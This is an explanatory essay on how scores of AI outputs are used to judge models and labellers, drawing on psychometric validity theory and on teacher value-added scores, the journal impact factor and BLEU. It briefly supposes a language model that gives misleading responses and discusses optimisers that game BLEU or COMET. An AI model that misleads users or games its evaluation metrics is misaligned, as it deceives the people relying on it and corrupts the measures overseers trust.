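# Using scores of AI outputs to judge models and the people who label them

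## What is scored and what is judged

People learn what an AI model can do mostly by scoring what it produces. A person or a program marks an output as correct or wrong, honest or misleading, or better or worse than another. People then often use these scores to judge the model's ability or character, or whether the person who gave the scores works carefully. For more than a century, psychometrics, the science of measuring mental qualities with tests, has studied how to judge people from their individual answers, and researchers who evaluate AI have adopted much of its vocabulary.

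Suppose a company gives a language model 50 prompts and collects 20 responses to each, 1,000 in all. (One prompt can yield many different responses because such models usually pick their words partly at random.) The company pays five labellers to read every response and mark it "misleading" or "not misleading". It records a response as misleading in its results table if at least three labellers mark it so, which happens with 100 responses, or 10%.

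Three people then use the table, all relying on the same 5,000 marks. An engineer rewrites the 100 misleading responses. A reviewer sees the 10% and writes that the model is dishonest. A manager counts how often each labeller departed from the majority, dismisses the opinion of the one who did so most, and stops sending that person work. The engineer needs the marks to be right about individual responses. The reviewer needs them to support a claim about the model, including how it would respond to untried prompts, and the manager needs them to support a judgment about a labeller.

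### The units in the table

A conclusion's unit of analysis is the kind of thing the conclusion is about. The unit is a response in "Response 412 is misleading" and the model in "The model is dishonest", even if response 412 is part of the evidence for the second conclusion. The example contains five kinds of unit.

| Unit | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Response | One output of a model to one prompt, the smallest thing that people usually score | 1,000 responses |
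| Item | One question or task in a test, which a model may receive many times | 50 prompts, each put to the model 20 times |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the responses | The 50 prompts and the three-out-of-five rule |
| Model | The system that produces the responses | One model |
| Labeller | A person who scores, ranks or tags AI outputs or other data for pay | Five people |

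The grader is whoever or whatever scores a model's responses. Here the graders are the labellers, but a grader can also be a program, often another language model. The counts in the last column matter because treating 1,000 responses to 50 prompts as 1,000 independent observations of the model overstates how much we know about it.

### What goes into a single label

A label carries some information about the response, the prompt, the model and the labeller together. When a labeller calls a response misleading, the response may be misleading, the prompt may have asked for a one-line answer to a question that can't be answered in one line, the model may respond this way to nearly everything, or the labeller may set a very low bar for the word "misleading". Each of these would produce the same label, and usually several are true at once.

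An average doesn't show how much a model's results vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose models answer each of 50 prompts 20 times. A model that gives two misleading responses to every prompt scores 10%, and so does one that gives 20 misleading responses to each of five prompts and none to the other 45. The engineer would want to treat these cases differently, and so should the reviewer. In 2026, *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described a real pair of this kind. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of tasks: word problems about simple tables, and questions on whether a logical statement is valid. The models' results were more consistent on any one table problem than on any one logic question, but they varied more from one table problem to the next than from one logic question to the next.

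Scores can vary more with the labeller than with the model. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) asked eight language models to summarise sentences in emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the emojis caught the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences. Every speaker rated every model on every sentence, giving 6,960 ratings, so the researchers could split the variation in ratings by source. The speaker accounted for 22.1% of it, the sentence for 18.8% and the model for 0.7%. The rest came from combinations of these factors, such as one speaker's preference for one model's emojis, and from noise.

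The speakers' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, but these differences don't affect the ranking when everyone rates every model, because a generous speaker raises all the models' scores alike. Disagreement about particular models did change the ranking. Leaving out one speaker changed the winner in two cases out of three. Three people judging emojis is close to a worst case, and the shares will differ elsewhere.

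In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used language models to grade 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance (a measure of spread) in the average score, and graders' differing verdicts on particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Messing ran the same kind of analysis on a multiple-choice test with an answer key, which requires no judgement from a grader. There, differences between questions within the same category accounted for 72.2%. These percentages are shares of the uncertainty in an average, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Sadab and Sakhawat, who analysed individual ratings. Messing's two results can be compared with each other, though, and they fit the guess that graders matter more where scoring requires more judgement.

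Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write the separation down as an equation. They studied ratings of how hateful social media comments are, where each rater answers ten survey questions about a comment on scales such as "disagree" to "strongly agree". Their model, which comes from a branch of psychometrics named after Georg Rasch, gives the odds that a rater chooses answer *k* over the answer one step below it:

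log (P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard the survey question is to endorse, α is how high the individual rater sets the bar, and τ<sub>k</sub> is the height of the step up to answer *k*. The running example has one question with two possible answers, so δ and τ combine into one constant. Suppose a labeller with an average bar would mark a certain response misleading half the time. For the same response, the equation gives a probability of 73% for a labeller whose bar is one unit lower and 27% for one whose bar is one unit higher.

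To judge the model and not just the response, an analyst has to split the θ in this equation again, into a part for the model, a part for the prompt and a remainder specific to that response. The analyst can't do this with a single label, but can with a table of labels if several labellers mark the same responses, the model responds to each prompt several times, and there are enough prompts and more than one model to compare.

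The manager's inference may be no safer than the reviewer's, because a labeller's disagreement does not always reflect on that labeller. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018), which presents a method for collecting labels from crowds of workers, traces disagreement to the worker, the material and the set of labels on offer. Careful workers also disagree when a sentence is unclear or a label is ambiguous, so the method weights a worker's quality score by the quality of the material and labels that the worker had to deal with. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) illustrates the effect with an example. If 19 of 20 workers choose label A and one chooses B, the lone worker's score falls heavily, but if the workers split evenly over ten labels, the penalty is smaller. This protects a worker who dissents on an unclear item, but not one who is right when the other 19 are wrong, which is the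 case the company most needs to catch.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

Honesty is a construct, a quality that people infer from scores because they can't observe it directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which anyone can measure directly. If a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, its 75% accuracy on those problems is a criterion, from which people might infer the construct "mathematical reasoning". In the running example, the reviewer can count the share of responses that most labellers marked misleading, and infers the construct of dishonesty from that share.

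It is not obvious what a word like "dishonest" means when applied to a model. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to give language models psychological tests, treats a construct in a model as a systematic pattern in its responses and makes no claim about a mental state behind it. On that reading, "dishonest" could just mean "often produces misleading responses under certain conditions". Most readers of the reviewer's verdict will take the word to mean more than that. But a model that has a fact wrong can mislead people repeatedly without anything resembling an intention to deceive, and the labellers marked only the responses, not the reasons for them.

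Reliability is how far a score would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement under equally acceptable conditions. If five other labellers with the same instructions read the 1,000 responses and picked out nearly the same 100, the marks would be reliable in that respect. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical treatment of the subject, writes an observed score X as a true score T plus a random error E, and defines reliability as a ratio of variances:

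reliability = variance of T / variance of X

A ratio near 1 means that almost all the differences between scores are repeatable. "True" is a misleading name, since T is only the part of the score that would stay the same if the measurement were repeated, whatever that part consists of.

The usual reference on validity is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American professional bodies for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). It defines validity as how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. By this definition, a claim that a test is valid must specify the interpretation and the use. The labellers' marks might be valid for choosing which responses to rewrite, if a check against the facts shows that the marked responses do mislead, but still give poor support to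 a verdict on the model's character.

A kitchen scale can be reliable without being valid for a particular use. Suppose a scale adds 500 grams to everything, so a one-kilogram bag of flour reads about 1,500 grams every time. If the true weights of many bags have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 100 grams, and the scale's random error has a standard deviation of 10 grams, the reliability is 100² / (100² + 10²), or 0.99. The extra 500 grams don't affect this result, because a constant has no variance. These almost perfectly reliable readings are invalid for working out postage, but the same readings are good for finding out which of two bags is heavier, and by how much.

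A mistake shared by all the labellers is like the scale's 500-gram error. If the company's instructions led every labeller to mark any response without a source as misleading, the five would agree closely with each other and with a second panel, and the 10% would be consistent but wrong. A comparison between two models would hold or not depending on whether both left out sources equally often. That can't be assumed, whereas the scale's error is the same for every bag.

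Test design can produce the same result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, notes that a benchmark can repeatedly return the same score while leaving out part of what it is meant to cover. Sachdeva and Boudol found a subtler case when nine language models rated comments for hatefulness. The models agreed well on the question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the steps of the answer scale came out in the wrong order, a flaw that checking agreement alone would have missed. A higher answer did not consistently require a more hateful comment than the answer below it.

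Marks need some reliability to be valid. If they changed at random with each new panel, they could not support the engineer's rewriting list or anything else.

### Why people repurpose scores

Repurposing a score means using it for a claim or decision other than the one its makers designed and checked it for. The company collected marks to find misleading responses, so the manager repurposes them by using them to decide who gets work.

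Benchmarks often score models on items made for another purpose because the data already exist. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 42.6% took at least some of their items from earlier benchmarks. The practice is older in computer vision. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a finding by Koch and colleagues that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent papers came from other domains. Reused items keep features that suited their original purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that contestants take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

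Limited resources are another reason. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but noted that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. The manager in the example is in this position. Counting disagreements in an existing table takes a minute, while having an expert re-mark a few hundred responses takes days.

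If another company reports that 12% of its model's responses were misleading, someone will compare that figure with the 10%, whether or not the prompts, labellers and instructions match. Even when the prompts are identical, a percentage alone doesn't show whether it is meant to describe a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark or its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. NIST separates the two and reports that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

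Repurposing a score is not wrong in itself. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a score that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one: Olympiad results are weak evidence of human-level reasoning but reasonable evidence that a model can do textbook linear algebra. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured, and each step from score to decision can fail separately. AERA, APA and NCME hold that whoever proposes a new use must justify it, and must gather fresh evidence if the old evidence does not cover it. In their example, a mathematics test works well for placing students in courses, but this does not show that its scores are fit for evaluating the students' teachers.

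In the example, the reviewer would need responses to other prompts and some way to tell deception from error. The manager would need gold items (items with an answer fixed in advance) or an expert's reading of the responses on which the dissenting labeller disagreed with all the others. The engineer needs the least extra evidence, since the company collected the marks to find bad responses, but someone should still have checked a sample of the 100 against the facts.

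## Finding out what a score was built for: three earlier cases

The mathematics test that AERA, APA and NCME describe is good for placing students but unproven for rating their teachers. Most US states raised the same problem in practice during the 2010s, when they brought students' test results into teacher evaluation. Similarly, universities came to use the journal impact factor to judge scientists, and researchers applied BLEU, a score for machine translation, to almost any program that writes text. In all three cases, critics went back to find out what the score's makers had scored, for whom, and what they had checked, as an evaluator should when a score is put to a new use.

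### Student test scores and teachers

States test students in mathematics and reading to find out what they have learned. In 2009 only 15 states required teacher evaluations to include data on students' progress, but by 2015, 43 did (Education Week, 2019). Federal grants had encouraged the change, and many reformers were unhappy with the old evaluations, which rated nearly every teacher good or great.

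Comparing classes by their average scores would mostly reward teachers for having well-off students. A value-added model tries to avoid this by predicting each student's score from earlier scores, and sometimes from family background, and crediting the teacher with the difference. In Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, the equation is

A = βX + μ + ε

where A is the student's test score, X stands for earlier scores and other known characteristics, β for how strongly these predict the score, μ for the teacher's value-added and ε for everything else.

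Suppose a class of 25 has earlier results that predict an average of 60 points, and it averages 63. The model attributes the extra 3 points to the teacher. But if individual students' scores typically differ from their predictions by 10 points, chance alone will move the class average by about 10/√25, or 2 points. The 3 points may also include the effects of a small class or of private tutoring, both of which the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) lists among the things a model may leave out. The statement adds that most studies attribute 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to differences between teachers. Teachers may still matter a great deal to their students, but the model has to separate a fairly small effect from many larger influences.

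In 2010, Schochet and Chiang of Mathematica Policy Research estimated for the US Department of Education how often such a model would misjudge a teacher. *Problems with the use of student test scores to evaluate teachers*, by Baker, Barton and colleagues, reports their results. When the model is used to tell unusually good or poor teachers from average ones, the error rate is 36% with one year of data per teacher and 26% with three. Reducing it to 12% would take ten years of data.

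With three years of data, the system would label about a quarter of average teachers as outstanding or poor, and would miss about a quarter of the teachers who really are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teachers are outstanding or poor. The system would flag 148 of them along with 208 of the 800 average teachers, so most of the flagged teachers would be average.

These rates cover only imprecision. A model can also be systematically wrong, for example if a principal regularly gives one teacher the most difficult students. Baker and colleagues point to a study that ran a value-added model backwards and found that students' fifth-grade teachers "predicted" their fourth-grade scores. Fifth-grade teachers can't affect fourth-grade scores, so schools must have been sorting students into classes by ability.

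In November 2015 the American Educational Research Association's *AERA Issues Statement on the Use of Value-Added Models* (2015) announced a formal position. AERA advised against using the models for high-stakes decisions about educators and set eight technical requirements for any use in evaluation. VAMboozled!'s *Just Released*, a blog post by a researcher who contributed to the statement, quotes them at length. In brief:

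1. The tests must meet professional standards of reliability and validity for this purpose, and must cover the subject taught and the full range of students' achievement.
2. Separate evidence must support each claim that anyone makes from the scores.
3. The scores must draw on several years of data and enough students, and must come with estimates of uncertainty.
4. The tests must be comparable from year to year.
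5. Nobody should calculate scores for grades or subjects that lack standardized tests of proven reliability and validity.
6. Nobody should use the scores alone.
7. Those who run the system must keep monitoring its technical quality and its consequences, including unintended ones.
8. Reports must state the error in the scores and in any ratings based on them, and how accurately any cut-off classifies people.

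AERA held that evaluators cannot meet these requirements in most settings. In Mathematica's *AERA Sets a Low Bar for Teacher Evaluation* (2016), Elias Walsh replies that most value-added models in use meet them easily. AERA and Walsh seem to read the list differently. Walsh reduces it to good tests, several years of data, reported imprecision, the use of other measures alongside the scores, and continuous monitoring. He leaves out the demand for separate evidence behind each claim, which is probably the hardest to satisfy.

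Walsh's other point, that classroom observation would fail the same requirements outright, is harder to answer. AERA recommended observation among its alternatives, but schools often use it as the only measure and almost always ignore its imprecision. A principal may watch one of the hundreds of lessons a teacher gives in a year, and the students' background or the teacher's race or gender may affect the principal's judgement. Brookings' *Response to AERA statement on value-added measures* makes a similar complaint, and adds that value-added scores are about as reliable as performance measures in other jobs of similar complexity. None of this makes a value-added score accurate enough to justify dismissing someone. But a school that drops the score will still decide who gets tenure, using other evidence that may be worse.

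The best evidence for value-added scores comes from Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, who linked the school records of about a million children in a large urban district to tax records from early adulthood. Students whose teacher in a single grade had a value-added score one standard deviation higher were 0.82 percentage points more likely to attend college at age 20, against an average of 37%, and earned 1.3% more at 28.

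Perhaps those students would have done better anyway. To check, the economists looked at what happened when teachers changed schools. If a high-scoring fourth-grade teacher leaves, the next group of fourth-graders should do slightly worse than the last, even though the families are much the same. This method gave an effect on college attendance of 0.86 points, nearly identical to the first estimate, but it was too imprecise to give a useful estimate for earnings. An earlier paper by the same economists found little or no bias in models that account for students' previous scores, so the sorting of students into classes may be less of a problem than the backwards test suggests.

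A score with a 26% error rate can still predict people's lives. Chetty and colleagues estimate that only 3.2% of the elementary mathematics teachers placed in the bottom 5% by three years of data are really better than the median. Few good teachers fall below such an extreme cut-off, but many ordinary ones would fall below a cut-off nearer the middle. Chetty and colleagues also estimate that if officials knew each teacher's true value-added, replacing the bottom 5% with average teachers would produce a gain in the first year worth $407,000 per class in students' future earnings. With estimates from three years of data, the gain would be $266,000. Errors would therefore reduce the benefit to students by about a third, which might still leave a worthwhile policy, but misjudged teachers would lose their jobs.

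The two sides agree that test scores can be one part of evaluating teachers. In *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, a web page that summarises their research, the three economists call value-added one useful input into identifying great teachers. Baker and colleagues accept test scores as one piece of information among several.

Scores can carry real information about teachers, but the reforms built on them mostly disappointed. Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, compared states that changed their evaluation systems at different times and found no effect on student achievement on average. Their estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.017 standard deviations. Wyckoff (2026), in *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?*, finds meaningful gains in Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington, DC, but little or none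 in Houston and 44 state systems, and blames how officials carried out the policy more than its design. Many states have since backed away from the reforms. By 2022 only 30 used measures of student growth, according to the National Council on Teacher Quality's survey *State of the States 2022* (2022).

### The journal impact factor and scientists

A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations in 2025 to anything it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of research articles and reviews it published in those two years. It is roughly the average number of citations per paper.

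Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the journal impact factor in the early 1960s to help choose journals for the *Science Citation Index*, a record of which papers cite which. Total citations favoured the largest journals. Garfield notes in *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor* that one of these, the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, published 6,500 articles in 2004 alone. Dividing citations by the number of papers gave small but influential journals a chance. The average was a sensible choice because Garfield and Sher were selecting whole journals.

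Universities and funders later used the same number to judge scientists, assuming that any paper in a high-impact journal must have a high impact itself. A made-up journal with 100 papers shows the problem with this assumption.

| Papers | Citations to each | Total citations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 8 | 20 | 160 |
| 30 | 3 | 90 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The 100 papers have 500 citations in total, an average of 5. But 90 papers have fewer than 5, and the median (the middle value when the papers are ranked by citations) is 1. Without the top two papers, the average would be about 3.

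If half the papers in a second journal have three citations and half have one, its average is 2. If we draw one paper at random from each journal, the paper from the second journal has more citations 35% of the time, fewer 25% of the time, and the same number 40% of the time. A hiring committee that prefers the author in the first journal because its average is 5 rather than 2 will pick the less-cited paper more often than the more-cited one.

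Real distributions are also very uneven. According to *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, Per Seglen objected in now-classic papers that only a small fraction of a journal's articles have close to the average number of citations. *Citation distribution profile in Brazilian journals of general medicine* examined three journals, and in one of them more than half the papers received no citations in the period studied, so the median was zero regardless of the average.

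A journal's impact factor gives some indication of how often its individual papers are cited. *Bibliometrics of systematic reviews* tracked citations to reviews of medical evidence. It found that 14% of the reviews in higher-impact journals were in the least-cited quarter of all the reviews, while 15% of those in journals with the lowest impact factors, or none, were in the most-cited quarter. Both figures would be around 25% if citations were unrelated to impact factor. But someone comparing two authors could look up the citations to their papers instead.

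In 2013 scientists and publishers issued the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). It asks institutions not to use journal-based numbers as a substitute for judging individual papers, or in decisions on hiring, promotion and funding. EASE's *The San Francisco Declaration on research assessment* (2013), a summary from an association of science editors, gives the reasons. A few papers probably account for most of a journal's citations, and impact factors differ between fields and mix reviews with original research.

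Because citations are uneven, a journal's average is a poor guess at one paper's citations, but citations are only a rough sign of a paper's worth. If luck largely determines which papers people cite, and if a selective journal's reviewers are good judges, the journal's name might be evidence of a paper's worth that the paper's own citation count doesn't provide. Defending the practice on those grounds requires evidence about the reviewers' judgement, which the impact factor does not supply.

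### BLEU and single sentences

BLEU came out of a bottleneck at IBM. People building translation systems wanted to know each day whether the latest change had helped, and human judges took weeks. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed a program that compares a system's output with one or more reference translations by humans. It counts how many of the output's single words also occur in a reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in a reference. With p₁ to p₄ as the four proportions of matches, the score is

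BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)<sup>1/4</sup>

BP is a penalty for output that is too short. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e<sup>1−r/c</sup>, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output.

Suppose the reference translation is "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote." A system that produces "The minister resigned on Monday before the vote" gets the order of events wrong, but it matches 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 pairs of consecutive words, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 sequences of four. Its BLEU score is 0.59, which is high. Another system produces "On Monday, following the vote, the minister stepped down." This is a good translation, but no three words in a row match the reference, so its BLEU score is zero.

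Papineni and colleagues knew that the score is unreliable for individual sentences. Their program adds up the matches across the whole test set before calculating the score, in the hope that errors on single sentences will largely cancel out over several hundred. In their own test, BLEU ranked five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people, in the same order as human judges did. This is encouraging, but five is a small number, and it was not very hard to tell human translations from machine translations in 2002.

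BLEU was free and instant, its scores were easy to compare across papers, and researchers soon used it well outside its original role. They used it to score single sentences, summaries, image captions, chatbot replies and computer code. A chatbot can answer a question well in many ways that share hardly a word, so matching one reference means much less there than in translation.

Researchers questioned BLEU even as a measure of whole translation systems. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) described a competition in which the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. The broadest review, Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. The evidence supported using BLEU for its original purpose, giving developers of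 translation systems quick feedback, but not for judging individual texts, scoring anything other than translation, or settling scientific questions.

Learned scores have largely replaced BLEU in translation research. COMET, a neural network introduced in 2020, reads the source sentence, the translation and a reference, and predicts the rating a human would give. The annual WMT conference on machine translation compares such scores with human ratings, and its 2022 report was subtitled "Stop Using BLEU". For important comparisons, researchers also pay professional translators to mark each error and how serious it is, and many now use language models as graders. These methods handle paraphrase far better than BLEU does, but their makers have checked them mainly on translation, so anyone who uses one to score legal summaries will need to check it again for that purpose.

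### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Even a score that suits its purpose can stop working once people act on it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials use it to control something. At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a number for social decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both describe a number losing its meaning, but Campbell's also covers damage to the work being measured.

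We can use test scores to judge teaching because good teaching raises them. But teachers can also raise them by drilling students on the question format or changing answers after the test. They have little reason to do either when nothing depends on the scores, but some will if their jobs do, and a high score is then weaker evidence of good teaching.

Baker and colleagues give examples from other professions. When governments in the United States and Britain tried ranking heart surgeons by their patients' survival, surgeons had a reason to turn away the sickest patients. When the US Department of Labor rewarded job centres for placing unemployed workers, counsellors steered people away from training and towards jobs that were easy to find but might not last.

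This weakens the evidence for value-added. The American Statistical Association notes that the supporting studies came from districts where little depended on the scores, and that their results may not hold where teachers can lose their jobs. Chetty and colleagues give the same warning about their own findings and suggest repeating the study in a district that evaluates teachers this way. But they argue that if the signal weakens only gradually as the stakes rise, the best policy would still give value-added some weight.

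Since the 2011–12 school year, Tennessee has rated teachers on several measures, including value-added, and new teachers need high ratings to get tenure. Taylor (2026), in *The Lasting Benefits of Tougher Tenure Rules*, found that the value-added of teachers working towards tenure rose by 4.7% of a standard deviation of student scores beyond the usual early-career growth. About half of the rise came from the new evaluations and half from the tenure rules. The rise may well reflect better teaching, but it is hard to tell, because value-added was part of the rating and so was the measure teachers had most reason to raise by other means. College attendance, or a test that did not count towards anyone's rating, would be a better check.

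A program can produce the same effect without anyone trying to cheat. From about 2003, developers routinely let a program adjust a translation system's settings until its BLEU score was as high as possible. Such a program keeps changes that raise the score, including ones that no reader would call an improvement. COMET is open to the same problem. If a system writes 50 translations and keeps the one that COMET rates highest, that translation's high COMET score is weak evidence that it is good.

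### Questions to ask of any score

Together the cases suggest some questions for anyone who meets a score in a new role, such as the company's 10% of misleading responses.

1. Who made the score, and for what decision? The original paper or instructions are the place to look, because later users tend to describe a score by what they want from it. The company wanted to find responses to rewrite.
2. What did the makers check it on? A score that works for whole test sets or journals may fail on a single sentence or paper. If the company has compared only its overall percentage with an expert's, it does not yet know whether the mark on response 412 is right.
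3. What else could raise or lower it? For teachers this included tutoring and the way schools assigned students. For the company it includes the choice of prompts and the wording of the labellers' instructions.
4. How often will the decision be wrong with the data available, and who bears the cost? An unnecessary rewrite wastes a few minutes, but a labeller whom the manager wrongly drops loses income.
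5. What would people use instead, and has anyone tested it as strictly? A manager who stops counting disagreements may fall back on personal impressions.
6. Did anything depend on the score when the makers collected their evidence? If the company starts paying labellers for agreeing with the majority, they will have a reason to guess what the others will say, and the old evidence about their marks may no longer apply.

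## Stating the claim and the evidence it requires

The company in the example has to ask whether its labellers' marks are valid for a particular interpretation or use, not whether they are valid in general. Anyone who wants to interpret or use the marks has to say how, list what would have to be true for that to be justified, and show that it is true. Specialists call the result a validity argument.

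### From valid tests to valid interpretations

In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists usually judged a test by how well it predicted something observable. A test for trainee pilots was good if high scorers later passed flight school. This doesn't work for a construct such as anxiety, because nobody can observe a person's true level of anxiety and compare the test scores with it.

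The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way round this in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A theory of anxiety makes many predictions that researchers can check. For example, scores on an anxiety test should rise before an exam, fall after successful treatment, and have little to do with vocabulary. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of such connections a nomological network. If the predictions hold, they support both the theory and the reading of the scores as anxiety. If they fail, something is wrong with the theory or the test, though the failure alone may not show which. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," a line that Salaudeen and colleagues quote.

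In a 1989 handbook chapter, Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service treated validity as a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take. He also described two ways a score can fail. It can leave out part of the construct, as it would if labellers looked for false statements but ignored true ones arranged to deceive. It can also reflect something outside the construct, as it would if labellers marked responses down for bad spelling.

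Almost any fact about a test bears on a judgement as broad as Messick's, so it is hard to know where to start or when to stop. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, made this more manageable with an argument-based approach, which he introduced in 1992 and developed in 2006 and 2013. The evaluator first writes down every step of reasoning from the observations to the decision, including the assumption behind each step, and then tests the assumptions, starting with the most doubtful. Kane borrowed the form of a step from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described how a general rule leads from a fact to a conclusion. The rule needs support and may have exceptions. The more ambitious an interpretation is, the more steps it takes and the more evidence it needs.

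The 2014 *Standards* from AERA, APA and NCME reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". They ask test makers to state each intended interpretation and use, to give evidence for each, and to warn users about likely interpretations that nobody has checked. Anyone who proposes a new use must provide evidence for it, as must anyone who promises a particular benefit from using the score.

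The evidence can come from five sources: the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how the test's parts relate to each other, how its scores relate to other measures, and the effects of using it. A manager who wants to drop the labeller with the most disagreements would first have to write down why disagreeing with the majority should indicate careless work. The manager could then ask the labellers how they reached some of their verdicts, compare their disagreements with their results on gold items, and watch whether they start copying each other once they can lose work for disagreeing.

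The last of the five kinds is controversial. In 1997 the American testing specialists James Popham and William Mehrens argued that the consequences of testing matter but are not part of validity. A thermometer can give the correct temperature even if somebody makes a foolish decision based on the reading. Lorrie Shepard and Robert Linn argued the same year that consequences are part of validity, because people use a test for a purpose, and evidence for that use has to include whether the test achieves the purpose and what other effects it has.

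The Dutch psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden went further in 2004 and rejected the idea that validity belongs to interpretations. They argued that a test is valid if the quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause differences in the scores. This is a demanding standard for judging a model dishonest, since someone would have to show that the model has a quality that deserves to be called dishonesty and that this quality produces the scores.

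Messick held that bad effects count against validity only if they come from a fault in the measurement. If the manager drops a labeller whose dissenting marks were right, the fault lies in treating agreement as accuracy, so Messick would count the harm against this use of the marks. If the labeller was careless, the lost income is still a harm, but it doesn't show a fault in the measurement. Both sides want somebody to look at the likely effects before the manager acts, so in practice the dispute is mostly about what to call the study of consequences and who has to do it.

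### From one mark to a decision

In the example, five claims can lead from a mark on one response to a decision about the model, and each goes further than the one above it.

| Claim | What it adds to the assumptions | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| At least three labellers marked response 412 misleading. | The company recorded the marks correctly. | The original marks |
| 10% of the 1,000 responses are misleading. | The majority is usually right, and its mistakes in the two directions roughly cancel out. | An expert's reading of some marked and some unmarked responses |
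| About 10% of responses to similar prompts would be misleading. | The 50 prompts are typical of the wider set. | A record of how the company chose the prompts, and results for each prompt |
| The model tends to mislead. | The pattern extends to other situations, and the model is the reason for it. | Other kinds of prompt, and other models' responses to the same prompts |
| The company should not deploy the model. | Deployment would do more harm than good, compared with the alternatives. | The cost of a misleading response, and how often the alternatives mislead |

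The change from "marked" to "are" is easy to miss. Suppose an expert reads all 1,000 responses, agrees with 80 of the 100 marks, and finds another 45 misleading responses that the majority passed. The true figure is then 125, or 12.5%, so the 10% in the results table is too low. The engineer's list of responses to rewrite is mostly right but incomplete.

Generalizing to similar prompts introduces sampling error. Suppose all 100 misleading responses came from five of the 50 prompts. Then the data amount to five failures in 50 prompts, and a standard 95% interval for the rate across similar prompts runs from about 4% to 21%. An analyst who treated the 1,000 responses as independent would get an interval of 8% to 12%, which is far too narrow. NIST has published statistical methods for this kind of problem, but they can't correct for unrepresentative prompts. If someone wrote the 50 prompts to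 provoke misleading responses, the model's rate in ordinary use could be well below 4%.

"The model tends to mislead" describes a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations. The sentence leaves out both that range and how the model compares with others. If nine other models mislead just as often on the same 50 prompts, the prompts are probably responsible. A model may also give misleading responses because it doesn't know the answer, so the reviewer should check whether it answers correctly when the question is worded differently.

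Whether to release the model depends on values as well as facts. A 10% rate of misleading answers might be tolerable if an editor reads every response before a customer does, but not if the responses are medical advice that goes straight to patients. The alternative also matters, because withholding the model could make things worse if the company's own staff give misleading answers 15% of the time.

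An argument of this kind is only as strong as its weakest step. Hiring ten more labellers would give better evidence about the 1,000 responses, but it wouldn't correct for unrepresentative prompts. Sometimes the best way to strengthen the argument is to leave a step out. If the company plans to use the model only for questions like the 50 it tested, it can use the estimated 10% to decide whether to deploy the model. It doesn't need to establish whether the model also tends to mislead in other situations, which would take much more evidence.

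### Distance between the measurement and the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues classify claims about AI by whether they concern what was measured, something else that could be measured directly, or a construct. In their framework, every claim requires evidence that the test covers the relevant material (content validity) and that its results hold in other settings (external validity). Any further evidence required depends on how far the claim is from the measurement.

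In their example, a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that it can solve olympiad problems in general requires evidence that the 20 cover the usual topics and that the model does as well on new ones. This evidence is enough because the claim and the test are both about solving olympiad problems.

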